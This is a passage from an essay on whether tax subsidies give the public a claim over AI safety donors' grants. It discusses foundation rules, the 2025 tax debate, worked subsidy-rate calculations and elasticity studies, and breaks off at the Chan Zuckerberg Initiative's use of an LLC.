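The subsidy gives Congress a reason to make sure the benefits arrive, but it doesn't settle how soon. In *Charitable Subsidies and Nonprofit Governance*, the tax scholar David Schizer argues that tax law should stay neutral about whether charities spend now or later, because a charity may have better opportunities or face worse problems later. The tax scholar Daniel Halperin wants the law to encourage current spending. An AI safety donor could side with either. A donor who expects the decisive years to come soon will want to spend far more than 5 percent anyway, while one who expects them in 2050 has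 a reason to save.

Foundations also pay a tax of 1.39 percent on their net investment income, which gives the public some money back but no say over the rest. If the whole $72 million in the example counted as taxable income, the tax would be about $1 million. Cambridge Associates' *New Taxes on Endowments and Foundations* found that payments averaged 0.07 percent of assets in a sample of foundations' tax filings.

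The best case for the 1969 rules combines the subsidy with the donor's continuing control of the money. The subsidy alone doesn't explain the rules, because they aren't strictest where it is largest. A cash gift to a public charity qualifies for a more generous deduction than a gift to most private foundations, yet public charities have no general payout requirement and usually don't have to publish their donors' names. The rules get stricter when the donor keeps control of the money after deducting it, which makes sense because a donor who gives to an independent charity can't easily get the money back or leave it idle.

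### Board seats and control over grants

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, suggests tying foundations' tax treatment to a small amount of public support and a minimum level of board diversity. Public charities must already show significant public support to keep their tax classification. Shiffrin hopes that a milder version of this test would make foundations somewhat more accountable without taking away their independence.

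Congress could make community seats on boards a condition of the subsidy, but the subsidy is a poor guide to who should fill them. All federal taxpayers share its cost, so a board member chosen on that basis would represent taxpayers in general, much as a member of Congress does. People who want community members on boards usually mean people affected by the grants, such as tenants in a city where a foundation funds housing. Those tenants would have just as good a claim if the foundation received no tax break. For AI safety, it isn't clear who the community would be, since the work is supposed to protect everyone.

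Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, comes closest to asking for public control. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, Saunders-Hastings describes favorable tax treatment as a "matching grant" from the public and asks why that grant should go to the foundations of the very rich. The government could instead collect the tax and hold a contest in which anyone could propose a use for the money, perhaps in blocks of $10 million or $50 million. Juries or lotteries would pick the winners.

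Suppose a donor gives $100 million to AI safety and receives tax relief worth $40 million. Under this plan, the donor would instead pay the $40 million in tax, and a jury would award it, perhaps to AI safety and perhaps to something else. The donor could still give the other $60 million to AI safety without asking anyone. The public would control only its own share, which seems right if that share really was $40 million. But the plan does this by withdrawing the subsidy, so it doesn't show that a donor who receives the subsidy under current law must let voters choose the grants.

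### Has the public already had its say?

Defenders of foundations can reply that voters elected the Congress that wrote these rules, so the public has already had its say. Schizer, like the critics, describes the deduction and the exemption as private allocation of public funds. But Congress authorized this, and it often lets others allocate public money, as when panels of experts award research grants. John Tyler, the foundation lawyer who wrote the Philanthropy Roundtable monograph with Brody, makes a similar point against Reich's *Just Giving*. State and federal governments have criticized, regulated and reaffirmed foundations for more than a century, and Tyler thinks this gives foundations a degree of democratic approval that Reich neglects.

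This is a good answer to a critic who claims a right over one donor's existing grants. It is a weak answer to a critic who wants different conditions, because past approval doesn't show that the current rules are good. Congress can also change the rules for existing foundations, as it did in 1969.

Congress came close to raising the tax on foundations' investment income in 2025. On May 22, the House passed a budget bill that would have kept the 1.39 percent rate for foundations with less than $50 million in assets and raised it to 2.78 percent for those with up to $250 million, 5 percent for those with up to $5 billion, and 10 percent for those above that. *Tax Provisions in House-Passed Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2025) gives a projected yield of $15.9 billion over ten years, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the increase would affect nearly 2,900 foundations.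 A foundation with $6 billion in assets and taxable investment income of 7.2 percent of that would have paid about $43 million a year instead of $6 million.

Senate Republicans removed the proposed tax increase on private foundations in June, and the law that President Trump signed on July 4 left it out, according to Council on Foundations' *One, Big, Beautiful Bill*. Fortune's *600% tax hike on private foundations cut from Trump’s BBB* (2025) credits the removal to two Republican senators, Todd Young and James Lankford, and a coalition of funders and nonprofits that included the Philanthropy Roundtable. Young consulted representatives of a dozen Indiana foundations and said the real target was a handful of large foundations accused of promoting "woke policies." JD Vance had made a version of the tax-subsidy argument in a 2021 speech, asking why foundations that funded causes he considered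 racist should get "special tax breaks." As vice president, he cast the tie-breaking Senate vote for the bill without the increase.

Both sides can use this episode. Elected representatives considered the tax treatment of foundations and decided not to change it, which is the process Schizer describes. But foundations had much better access to that process than most voters do. Some supporters of the increase also seem to have wanted to punish particular foundations for their views, which is a poor model for giving the public a say. And a higher tax would have reduced the subsidy without giving anyone a say in the grants.

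In *Foundation assets keep growing amid tax threats*, Cohn reported in June 2026 that foundation assets had reached nearly $2 trillion and that the administration was considering new taxes. Critics on the left want different changes, such as a higher payout, but expect little change soon. Collins and colleagues called structural reform a "pipe dream" under the current federal government.

### Other subsidies that come without a say

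If a subsidy alone gave the public a say, the public would have a say in many private decisions. Brody and Tyler made this point about mortgage interest, and it applies to pensions and churches too. Workers put untaxed money into pensions and later spend it as they like. Churches get the same exemption as other charities and their members can deduct what they give, yet churches don't have to file the annual return. In Boston Review, Kramer anticipated the reply that Congress doesn't give the rich low capital gains taxes in order to increase their influence over society. He asked why the intention should matter if the effect is the same.

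Reich answers that the purpose of a subsidy does matter. The economist Christopher Coyne had compared creating a foundation to buying a fancy car, since in both cases people spend their own money as they please. Reich replied in Boston Review that anyone who believes this should call for an end to tax incentives for giving. Congress gives donors a charitable deduction that car buyers don't get because gifts are supposed to benefit other people, so the public can reasonably ask whether they do.

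This deals with mortgages well enough, but it narrows premise 3. The public's claim now comes from the subsidy's purpose and extends only to checking that the money serves it. Pensions show how limited such a check can be. Congress subsidizes them so that people will have an income in old age. It generally makes savers start withdrawing the money in their seventies, much as it makes foundations pay out 5 percent, but it doesn't ask what savers buy with it.

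Churches are a harder case for the critic because gifts to them earn the same deduction as gifts to a soup kitchen. The critic could accept that churches should disclose more, or hold that religious freedom outweighs the public's claim. A critic who takes the second position concedes that a subsidized institution's independence sometimes matters more than that claim. A defender of AI safety donors will then argue that independent research deserves similar protection.

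### A part subsidy and a part say

Brody and Tyler's fallback argument is that most of the money is private even if the tax relief is a subsidy. Reich offers some support for this, saying that foundations are "supported mainly by private assets." On that view, a partial subsidy could justify giving the public at most a partial say. Collins and colleagues put the public's share much higher, at up to 73 cents of each dollar that an extremely rich American gives. Even if a real gift reached that figure, the donor would still supply the other 27 cents.

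Giving the public a say in proportion to its subsidy is also awkward in practice. Suppose the public's share is 40 percent and it receives four of the ten seats on a foundation's board. If the donor's six members always vote together, the public's members lose every simple-majority vote on which the two groups disagree. If two of the donor's members side with the public's members, the public's members win. Neither outcome gives the public 40 percent of the control. Saunders-Hastings's contest divides the money more cleanly, because a jury controls the public's dollars and the donor controls the rest.

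Private funders sometimes gain real influence over an organization by providing part of its money. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its executive director joined OpenAI's board. But the two organizations agreed to that in advance, and OpenAI could have turned the money down, whereas Congress has never made a board seat a condition of the charitable deduction.

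The proportionality objection therefore counts heavily against control and somewhat against board seats. It counts much less against disclosure or the ban on self-dealing, because these don't restrict the donor's choice of cause and because even a small investor is entitled to honest accounts.

### Paying for what majorities won't

Another objection is that, even if donors are subsidized, giving the public a say would defeat the subsidy's purpose. Elected governments tend to fund what the median voter wants, so people who want much more of some public good than that voter does can't get it through elections. The economist Burton Weisbrod, whom Schizer cites, defended the charitable deduction because it lets such minorities pursue public goals that a majority wouldn't endorse. Schizer adds that civil rights, women's rights and environmentalism began in nonprofits, and that governments took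 them up only after popular support had spread.

The legal scholar Saul Levmore compares tax relief to voting in *Taxes as Ballots* (1998). If a $1 million gift saves the donor $400,000 in tax, the donor has in effect directed $400,000 of public support to a chosen cause. Benshalom calls this the "voting with dollars" justification in *The Dual Subsidy Theory of Charitable Deductions*.

On Weisbrod's view, the low priority voters give AI is a reason for the subsidy. If hardly anyone names AI as the country's biggest problem, politicians gain little by funding research on it, and the deduction helps the few people who care a great deal pay for it themselves. Letting the majority veto their grants would remove that help in the cases where he thought it was useful.

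Through the deduction, a billionaire can direct thousands of times more public support than a teacher can. Benshalom objects that this lets individual donors direct public funds without majority approval. Schizer replies that small gifts add up, that rich people disagree with one another (George Soros and the Koch brothers fund opposing causes), and that the rich also have extra influence over elected officials. The point about small gifts is weak in AI safety, where a few large donors have supplied most of the charitable money. The rich do have extra influence over officials, but that is little reassurance about their influence over public subsidies.

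Weisbrod's argument also doesn't show that any particular unpopular cause deserves money. Majorities ignore some problems because the problems aren't serious. Schizer concedes that the government provides no quality control, so donors can direct public money to misguided causes and badly run organizations. Weisbrod's argument implies that AI safety donors shouldn't have to show that their causes are popular, but it gives taxpayers no reason to think the grants are good.

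In a 2019 post, "Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy," Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in AI safety, considered whether billionaires should pay the money in taxes instead of donating it, so that the public could decide how to spend it. Alexander argued that the government would mostly spend it on its usual priorities, and that the best philanthropy, such as the Gates Foundation's work on global health, does far more good. If that's right, it is a reason to keep the tax relief even at some cost to the treasury. But it doesn't refute premise 3, since people can have a say in something that is going well. The argument also relies on some of the most successful examples, while the deduction subsidizes the failures too.

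### Reich's pluralism and discovery arguments

Reich argued in a 2013 essay that foundations can earn their privileges in two ways. The pluralism argument is that foundations reduce "government orthodoxy" by letting more people decide which public goods to provide. The discovery argument is that they can take risks on social experiments over a longer period than companies or elected officials can. Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) reproduces both definitions.

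The discovery argument is that foundations' lack of accountability, which makes them suspect in a democracy, also lets them run long and risky experiments. Companies need customers and politicians need votes, so both have trouble paying for an experiment that may take 20 years and then fail. A foundation needs neither. Most of the loss from a failed experiment falls on private money, and a government or a company can adopt a successful idea and pay for it on a large scale.

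Reich prefers the discovery argument for foundations to the pluralism argument, because ordinary people's donations can also provide pluralism. He attaches conditions to the discovery argument. He has suggested that a foundation should have at least $10 million or $50 million, so that it can have some influence, and *Just Giving* proposes limited lifespans and reviews by outside experts. Reich answered "I don't know" when asked, in effect, whether foundations do enough discovery work to justify their subsidies.

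Critics have raised several objections to the theory. Saunders-Hastings doubts that the rich are especially good at discovery and questions whether their views lack influence in government. Philanthropy Daily objects that Reich dismisses small foundations, which are more varied and less able to dominate public life than the large ones Reich favors. Tyler thinks two roles are too few, and adds that foundations are timid partly because people attack them when they take risks. Tyler is a foundation's general counsel and so has an interest in the matter, but the point fits with Reich's own worry about reputation. More public pressure on grants could reduce the experimentation that is supposed to justify the subsidy.

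### Do AI safety grants meet Reich's standard?

AI safety grants of the 2010s fit the discovery argument well. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, for AI safety research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to help start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The systems that worried these funders didn't exist yet. Companies had little commercial reason to study them, few officials were interested, and the research might have produced nothing useful.

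The case is less clear now. In 2023 Britain set up a government institute to test advanced AI, and the leading AI companies have their own safety teams. This is partly a success for the early donors, since Reich says foundations do their job when they develop policy ideas that citizens and officials later approve. But once others are willing to pay for a line of research, a donor who keeps funding it is no longer discovering much.

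One way to assess a current grant is to ask whether a company or a government would fund the same work if the donor didn't. Companies want to control their own products, so they have a reason to pay for research on how to do that. They have less reason to pay outsiders to check their safety claims, and less still to pay people who argue that they should slow down. Governments may not want to fund criticism of their own AI policies. The $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research falls between work that companies have a reason to fund and work that they don't, because companies also study how to control deceptive AI systems, but Redwood can do so from outside.

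The case for grants that fund outside scrutiny may rest more on pluralism than on discovery. Shiffrin points out that independent foundations can be useful even when the majority turns out to be right, because someone has tested its position. Likewise, if outside researchers look hard for flaws in a company's safety claims and find none, the public learns something it couldn't have learned from the company alone.

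One couple's fortune has paid for much of AI safety's charitable work, so many groups have depended on the same few people's judgment about which risks matter. This funding adds a dissenting view to national politics, but it may limit pluralism within the field by leaving researchers who disagree with the main funder short of money. New donors with different views would strengthen the pluralism argument more than larger grants from the same source.

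## Calculating the subsidy in a gift

Brody and Tyler's fallback argument, that most of the money in a subsidized gift is still private, is true of only some gifts. Under the 2026 rules, the public's share of a very large gift of stock can range from 2 to 75 percent, depending on the donor's income, the kind of charity, and what the donor would otherwise have done with the stock.

A subsidy rate compares the tax the government collects when the donor makes the gift with the tax it would have collected if the donor had done something else. A rich shareholder could instead sell the shares and spend the money, sell them and leave the money to heirs, or hold them until death and leave them to either heirs or charity. Each alternative gives a different subsidy for the same gift.

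### The formula

The subsidy has up to three parts.

- The deduction lowers the donor's income tax. Its value is the amount the donor can actually deduct, multiplied by the rate at which the deduction saves tax.
- The donor avoids capital gains tax if they would otherwise have sold the shares. A charity can sell donated shares without paying this tax.
- The donor's estate avoids estate tax if the money would otherwise have gone to heirs.

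In symbols:

subsidy = tD + gG + e(V − tD − gG)

V is the value of the gift, D is the amount the donor can deduct, and G is the gain not yet taxed. The top rates in 2026 are 35 percent for the deduction (t), 23.8 percent for capital gains (g) and 40 percent for estates (e). The rate g is zero if the donor would not have sold the shares, and e is zero if the donor would have spent the money or left it to charity. D is zero for a gift to a 501(c)(4) organization and for money that stays in an LLC. The subsidy rate is the total divided by V.

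The estate tax part of the subsidy is less than 40 percent of the gift because the gift shrinks the estate by less than its full value. The donor keeps the income tax that the deduction saves, and would have lost part of the shares' value to capital gains tax by selling them.

### The 2026 rules for deductions

The top income tax rate is 37 percent, but since January 2026 a dollar of deduction has saved a donor in the top bracket only 35 cents. Congress enacted the limit in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026), and the IRS confirms that it applies to taxpayers in the 37 percent bracket. According to CharityWatch, donors reduce their itemized deductions by 2/37 of either those deductions or their income above the start of the top bracket, whichever is less. A $100 million deduction shrinks to about $94.6 million,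 which at 37 percent saves the donor $35 million in tax.

The 35-cent figure also applies only if the deduction offsets salary or other income taxed at the top ordinary rate. A founder's income may be mostly long-term capital gains and dividends, which have a top income tax rate of 20 percent. A deduction against that income saves only about 19 cents on the dollar. The subsidy is therefore at most 35 cents on the dollar, and probably much less for some of the richest donors.

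Donors can no longer deduct the first part of each year's giving, equal to 0.5 percent of adjusted gross income (roughly, a year's income before deductions like this one). The IRS's *Updates to the 2026 Form 1040-ES (NR)* (2026) lists this floor among the year's changes. Taylor, in *Ask the Editor, March 20*, explains that donors generally lose this amount for good unless they already have gifts to carry forward, in which case they can carry it forward too. The floor applies again to gifts carried into later years. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), a donor with an income of $500,000 carries $102,500 of gifts into 2027 and can deduct all but $2,500. The firm thinks the floor probably also applies to gifts carried forward from 2025, but says the law isn't entirely clear.

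The floor costs large donors little. The Congressional Research Service expects it to have a limited effect on giving because most people who itemize give far more than 0.5 percent of their income. Among those with incomes of $10 million or more, the average deduction in 2022 was 6.4 percent of income.

The annual limits on a donor's deductions matter far more. They depend on the recipient and on whether the shares are publicly traded. This table covers shares the donor has owned for more than a year.

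| | Public charity or donor-advised fund | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | Market value, up to 30 percent of income | Market value, up to 20 percent of income |
| Unlisted shares | Market value, up to 30 percent of income | Usually the donor's cost, up to 20 percent of income |

Donors can carry any excess forward for five years, but the same percentage limit applies each year, as ThinkAdvisor's *May an individual take a deduction for charitable contributions to private foundations* (2024) notes for the 20 percent limit. Any excess still unused after five years expires.

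The rule on unlisted shares can reduce the deduction to almost nothing. Suppose a founder paid $1,000 for shares in a private company that are now worth $100 million. If the founder gives them to a private foundation before the company goes public, the deduction is normally $1,000. If the founder gives them to a donor-advised fund instead, the deduction can be up to $100 million, subject to the income limit. Unlisted shares have no market price, so the deduction depends on an appraisal, and a generous appraisal increases the subsidy.

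The IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* sets out two exceptions. The market-value rule for listed shares stops applying once a donor and their family have given a foundation more than 10 percent of a company's stock, which could affect a founder with a very large stake. A private foundation counts as a public charity for these rules if it passes on everything it receives in a year within two and a half months of that year's end. A donor who wants the money spent quickly can have a foundation and still get the better deduction.

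### Example A: a donor who can use the whole deduction

A donor gives a private foundation $100 million of listed shares that cost almost nothing. Because of the 20 percent limit, the donor needs an income of at least $500 million to deduct the whole gift in one year. (For a gift to a donor-advised fund, $333 million would be enough.) The deduction saves the donor about $35 million. The figures below ignore the floor, which would reduce that saving by a little under $1 million.

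If the donor would otherwise have sold the shares this year and spent the proceeds, the gift also avoids capital gains tax. The rate is 23.8 percent, made up of the 20 percent tax on long-term gains and a 3.8 percent tax on investment income, so the donor avoids another $23.8 million, for a total of $58.8 million. If the donor had paid $40 million for the shares, the gain would be only $60 million and the avoided tax about $14.3 million.

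The result changes if the donor would have held the shares until death. US law doesn't tax the gain on shares that someone still owns when they die, so the gift avoids no capital gains tax. But if heirs would have inherited the shares, the estate would have owed 40 percent of their value, assuming the donor's other wealth exceeds the $15 million exemption. The donor keeps the $35 million saved by the deduction, so the gift makes the estate $65 million smaller. This avoids $26 million in estate tax, which brings the total subsidy to $61 million.

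| What the donor would otherwise have done | Deduction | Gains tax avoided | Estate tax avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold now and spent the money | $35m | $23.8m | $0 | $58.8m |
| Sold now and left the money to heirs | $35m | $23.8m | $16.5m | $75.3m |
| Held until death and left to heirs | $35m | $0 | $26m | $61m |
| Held until death and left to charity | $35m | $0 | $0 | $35m |

The public pays for more than half of this gift in the first three rows, so Brody and Tyler's fallback argument fails there. It succeeds in the last row, which matters for donors who have promised to give away most of their wealth, because their realistic alternative to giving now may be giving later. A charitable bequest also avoids estate tax, so the donor would have got that relief anyway, and giving the shares today adds only the $35 million.

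An outsider usually can't know which row is right, but can either calculate the subsidy for each plausible alternative and report the range, or weight the alternatives by likelihood. For example, if the donor had a one-in-four chance of selling this year and would otherwise have held the shares, the expected gains tax avoided is about $6 million. The first row is much more likely to apply to a founder who has sold shares every year for a decade than to one who has never sold any.

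The table also ignores growth and treats all the taxes as if they came due today. The income tax relief arrives within a year or so of the gift, but the estate tax might not have been due for 40 years. By then the estate would probably have grown, and so would the tax on it.

Economists usually use the tax price of giving, which is the cost to the donor of providing one dollar to charity. In the first row of the table, the price is 41.2 cents (1 − 0.35 − 0.238), because the donor gives up $41.2 million of spending so that the foundation can have $100 million. The Congressional Research Service prints a different formula for gifts of shares, in which a higher capital gains tax makes giving more expensive. This looks like a mistake, because donors avoid the tax by giving the shares away, so a higher tax should make giving cheaper. The text next to the formula also treats the 1997 cut in capital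 gains tax as raising the price.

Congress could remove the gains tax part of the subsidy and keep the deduction by taxing the gain as if the donor had sold the shares, an option the Congressional Research Service lists. This would reduce the subsidy in the first row to $35 million, the same as for a gift of cash. Another option is to let donors deduct only what they paid for the shares. In Example A, that would eliminate the deduction but keep the gains tax relief.

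A private foundation that sells the shares pays a 1.39 percent tax on the gain, which reduces the subsidy by about $1.4 million. Many states also tax income and allow similar deductions for charity, so the combined federal and state subsidy is often larger than the federal figures here.

### The foundation's later income

The formula measures the subsidy only on the day of the gift, so it leaves out the tax exemption for the foundation's later investment income, which Schizer treats as a separate subsidy. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the exemption's value with a 10 percent annual return and a 37 percent tax rate. A dollar grows to about $2.59 in ten years without tax and $1.84 with it.

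The gap is likely to be narrower for founders' shares. In the example, the whole return is taxed every year, but a founder who keeps shares that pay no dividend owes no tax on their growth until selling them. The tax saved also depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the shares, so the comparison should specify this. If the donor would have held them until death, the foundation's exemption on the growth saves little or no income tax.

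### Example B: a gift much larger than the donor's income

The donor in Example A needed an income of $500 million, which few billionaires have. A founder's wealth may be almost entirely in shares that have never produced taxable income. Suppose a donor with an income of $50 million a year gives a private foundation $1 billion of listed shares, again with a cost basis of almost zero.

The donor can deduct 20 percent of $50 million, or $10 million, in the year of the gift and in each of the next five years. That comes to $60 million if the donor's income stays the same and they make no other gifts. The remaining $940 million is never deducted. At 35 percent, the $60 million deduction is worth $21 million, or 2.1 percent of the gift. The floor takes $250,000 off each year's deduction, which lowers the total value to about $20.5 million.

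A gift to a donor-advised fund would save the donor somewhat more tax, because of the 30 percent limit. The donor could deduct up to $90 million over the six years and save $31.5 million, which is still only about 3 percent of the gift.

The other two parts of the subsidy have no such limit. If the donor would have sold the shares, the gift avoids $238 million in capital gains tax, more than 11 times the value of the deduction. If the shares would have gone to heirs, the avoided estate tax is even larger.

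| What the donor would otherwise have done | Subsidy rate in Example A | Subsidy rate in Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Sold now and spent the money | 58.8% | 25.9% |
| Sold now and left the money to heirs | 75.3% | 55.5% |
| Held until death and left to heirs | 61% | 41.3% |
| Held until death and left to charity | 35% | 2.1% |

In Example B, Brody and Tyler are right in three of the four rows. In the last row, the public's share is so small that it provides almost no support for the tax-subsidy argument. Multiplying the $1 billion gift by the 35 percent rate would give $350 million, nearly 17 times the true value of the deduction.

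The rates also show why a critic shouldn't concentrate on the charitable deduction when the donor is extremely rich. In the first three rows of Example B, most of the subsidy comes from avoiding the taxes on capital gains and estates. But the critic has to show that the donor would otherwise have paid those taxes, and the capital gains tax is especially easy to escape, because a donor who needs cash can borrow against the shares and never sell them.

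The donor could deduct more by raising their income, for instance by selling other shares. Each extra $100 million of income would let them deduct another $20 million that year. However, they would owe up to $23.8 million in tax on the sale and save at most $7 million from the larger deduction, so this makes sense only if they wanted to sell anyway.

### Where the 74 cents comes from

Public arguments about philanthropy often use a simpler number. In *‘Charitable giving’ isn’t what you think* (The Mining Journal, July 2026), former labor secretary Robert Reich wrote that up to 74 cents of every dollar donated to charity would otherwise have been paid in taxes. He credited the Institute for Policy Studies, which argues in *The True Cost of Billionaire Philanthropy* that ordinary taxpayers pay for the giving of the very rich.

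The calculation comes from a 2019 Tax Notes article by the law professors Roger Colinvaux and Ray Madoff. *Two Bold Proposals to Tax Wealth Across the Land* quotes it. For each dollar given, the donor saves 37 cents through the deduction and 20 cents in capital gains tax. The remaining 43 cents would have stayed in the estate, and estate tax at 40 percent would have taken another 17 cents.

This is the second row of the table for Example A, at slightly different rates. Colinvaux and Madoff used the old 37 percent value for the deduction and left out the 3.8 percent tax on investment income. Changing only the 37 to 35 gives 73 cents, the figure in the Institute for Policy Studies' *Gilded Giving 2026*. Adding the investment income tax as well gives 75 cents, so the 35 percent cap has barely changed the maximum.

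The 74-cent figure is calculated correctly, but for an extreme case. It assumes shares that cost nothing, an income large enough to use the whole deduction, and an estate that pays the full 40 percent. It also assumes that the donor would otherwise have sold the shares, paid the gains tax, and saved all the proceeds for heirs. Some people do this to diversify, but a donor who thinks mainly about heirs would more naturally keep the shares and avoid the gains tax. With that alternative, the figure is 61 cents in Example A and 41 cents in Example B.

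The subsidy may also exceed 74 cents in some cases. Colinvaux and Madoff point out that donors gain even more if they overvalue what they give, a recurring problem with assets that don't trade publicly. The figure still describes the top of the range, and people often drop the "up to" when they repeat it. It would be a mistake to apply 74 percent to a particular AI safety grant without checking each condition.

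### Schwab's $510.7 billion

In *The taxpayer cost of Big Philanthropy*, the journalist Tim Schwab tried to estimate what the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to donate most of their wealth, would cost American taxpayers. In May and June 2025, he listed the nearly 200 American signers and took their wealth from Forbes's running estimates. He assumed $1 billion for anyone missing from Forbes and used the last available estimate for signers who had died. Their combined wealth came to about $2 trillion.

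Schwab then assumed that every signer would donate 51 percent of this wealth, and that each donated dollar would reduce taxes by 50 cents. Half of 51 percent of $2 trillion is roughly $510 billion in lost tax revenue. Schwab thought gifts from six men, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Warren Buffett, could account for about $300 billion of that.

The result depends heavily on the 50 percent rate, a round number Schwab chose between the 40 percent estate tax and the 74 percent maximum. Schwab says the true rate for each donor is unknowable. The same gifts would cost about $756 billion at 74 percent and about $422 billion at 41.3 percent, the rate for a donor like the one in Example B who would otherwise have left the shares to heirs. If all the signers would have left the money to charity at death anyway, and their incomes were as small relative to their gifts as in Example B, the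 extra cost of giving it during their lifetimes would be about $21 billion.

A rate near 50 percent is reasonable if the signers' families would otherwise keep the money. Schwab's total of $510.7 billion is then a fair rough estimate of what the treasury would lose if the signers kept their promises, though Schwab acknowledges that some won't. The Congressional Research Service projects that tax subsidies for charity will cost $78 billion in fiscal year 2026, counting all donors but leaving out the estate tax and charities' own exemption. Comparing Schwab's total with that annual figure would greatly exaggerate the signers' share, because the total covers gifts spread over many years.

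### How much extra giving the tax relief buys

The subsidy rate measures what the treasury loses, and charities may gain more or less than that. Sugin pointed out that a donor who would have given the same amount without the deduction keeps the tax saving as a windfall. To estimate how common this is, economists measure the elasticity of giving, which is the percentage change in giving divided by the percentage change in its tax price. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a 10 percent increase in the price reduces giving by about 5 percent.

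The following table applies four elasticities to a $100 million cash gift from a donor who saves 35 cents in tax per dollar given. The deduction costs the treasury $35 million in every row. Without the deduction, the gift would be $100 million multiplied by 0.65 raised to the absolute value of the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Gift without the deduction | Extra giving | Extra giving per dollar of lost tax |
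|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| −0.5 | $80.6m | $19.4m | $0.55 |
| −1 | $65m | $35m | $1.00 |
| −1.71 | $47.9m | $52.1m | $1.49 |

At an elasticity of −1, charities gain exactly what the treasury loses. If donors respond less than that, the government could get more money to charities by ending the deduction and making grants.

Timing makes the elasticity hard to measure. In 1986, Congress announced that tax rates would fall over the next two years, so deductions would soon be worth less. Donations rose in 1986 and returned to their previous level by 1989. Many donors had apparently just made their gifts earlier. Researchers who ignore this will conclude that taxes have a large effect on how much people give, even if taxes mostly affect when they give.

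The Congressional Research Service reviewed seven studies that try to separate lasting effects from timing. William Randolph's 1995 study followed taxpayers over ten years and treated any departure from a person's average income, and the resulting change in tax rate, as temporary. He found a lasting elasticity of −0.51 when large donors were given more weight, but only −0.08 without that weighting, which was not statistically significant. The response to temporary changes was much larger, at −1.55 and −2.27. Jon Bakija repeated this kind of analysis in 2000 with public data and found little evidence of a lasting response.

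Gerald Auten and colleagues got a much higher figure in 2002, −1.26, from panels of tax returns that included 1986. But their model didn't account for taxpayers knowing that the 1986 changes were coming. Bakija and Robert McClelland used a similar method that did account for this and found −0.64. They also showed how much the method matters by applying an older kind of comparison, which ignored timing, to the same data and getting −1.22.

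The strongest evidence for a large response comes from Bakija and Bradley Heim's 2011 study. They used differences in state taxes to compare people who had the same income but faced different prices for giving. This gave an elasticity of −1.16, while changes in federal taxes gave −0.35. They trust the state figure more, because the federal one is more likely to reflect other differences between people with high and low incomes.

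After weighing these results, the Congressional Research Service settled on about −0.5, close to Randolph's weighted estimate. It also looked at national totals for the 1980s, when the top tax rate fell from 70 percent to 28 percent. For the richest donors, this raised the price of giving a dollar in cash from 30 cents to 72 cents, yet total charitable giving hardly changed as a share of the economy. This is weaker evidence than the panel studies, because the national total includes millions of people whose tax rates changed much less.

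By contrast, *How Tax Policy Affects Charitable Giving* pools earlier research and finds that each additional dollar of tax benefit raises donations by $1.30, which would make the deduction a good deal for charities. At a 35 percent rate, this corresponds to an elasticity of roughly −1.4. The estimate reflects a long-standing view among economists, but pooling doesn't correct a bias that many of the underlying studies share. The gap between Bakija and McClelland's estimates of −1.22 and −0.64 suggests that this timing bias can be large. An elasticity between −0.5 and −1 seems more likely for donors in general, so the deduction probably costs the treasury more than it adds to charity.

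The richest donors may respond differently to the deduction. Bakija and Heim's 2011 study estimated an elasticity of −1.71 for people with incomes above $1 million (the last row of the table). Their 2008 study, which relied more on changes in tax rates over time, estimated −0.49 for the same group, a figure not statistically distinguishable from zero. The behavior of people with incomes of $1 million is also a poor guide to that of a billionaire who has signed a pledge. It is therefore unclear whether the deduction has increased a very large AI safety donor's grants by more than it cost, by less, or not at all.

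The 35 percent cap raises the price of a cash gift from 63 cents to 65 cents, or 3.2 percent. Burleigh (2025), in *Trump's new tax policies will cut the wealthy's philanthropy*, reported an estimate by Indiana University's Lilly Family School of Philanthropy that the cap will reduce donations by $4.1 billion to $6.1 billion. At the Congressional Research Service's central elasticity of −0.5, donors in the top bracket would give about 1.6 percent less, so a loss of $4.1 billion a year would require them to be giving $256 billion a year. American individuals gave $392 billion in total in 2024, and they claim only about 63 percent of their giving as itemized deductions, which would be $247 billion. If the Lilly School's estimate covers one year, it therefore requires a stronger response from rich donors than that elasticity implies.

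Gifts at death appear to respond much more to tax. Most of the bequest studies that the Congressional Research Service reviewed found elasticities between −1.2 and −3, though one found no effect. The Service uses −2 in its own calculations. Estate tax relief reduces the price of a charitable bequest to 60 cents on the dollar. With an elasticity of −2, a $100 million bequest would have been $36 million without the relief, so the treasury loses $40 million and the charity gains $64 million. That makes estate tax relief look like much better value than the income tax deduction. However, these studies cover what people leave in their wills, and a donor who gives in their forties may not be thinking about estate tax.

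The income limits also weaken the claim that the deduction encourages very large gifts. The donor in Example B reaches the limit after giving $60 million. Giving another $940 million produces no further deduction, so the deduction can't be the reason for giving it. Removing the deduction would cost this donor $21 million on a $1 billion gift, which seems unlikely to change their mind. Capital gains and estate taxes are more likely to affect the size of the gift, because a donor who would otherwise have paid them saves more with every additional share they give.

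## How LLCs and non-deductible gifts change the calculation

Testing premise 4, that a particular donor received tax relief, means tracing the donor's shares until someone sells them or spends the proceeds. Money paid into an LLC or a 501(c)(4) organization isn't deductible, but the donor can still receive a subsidy. An LLC can make gifts that qualify for every income tax benefit in Example A, and a donor can avoid $23.8 million in capital gains tax on a $100 million gift that isn't deductible.

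### The tax treatment of a donor's LLC

The best-known philanthropic LLC is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI). In December 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, announced that they would use a company to give away 99 percent of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using For-Profits to Funnel Big Sums to Charities Raises Transparency Concerns* (2015) valued the shares at $45 billion. Fortune (2015) reported a securities filing in which Zuckerberg promised to transfer no more than $1 billion a year for the first three years and said he intended to keep majority voting control of Facebook.

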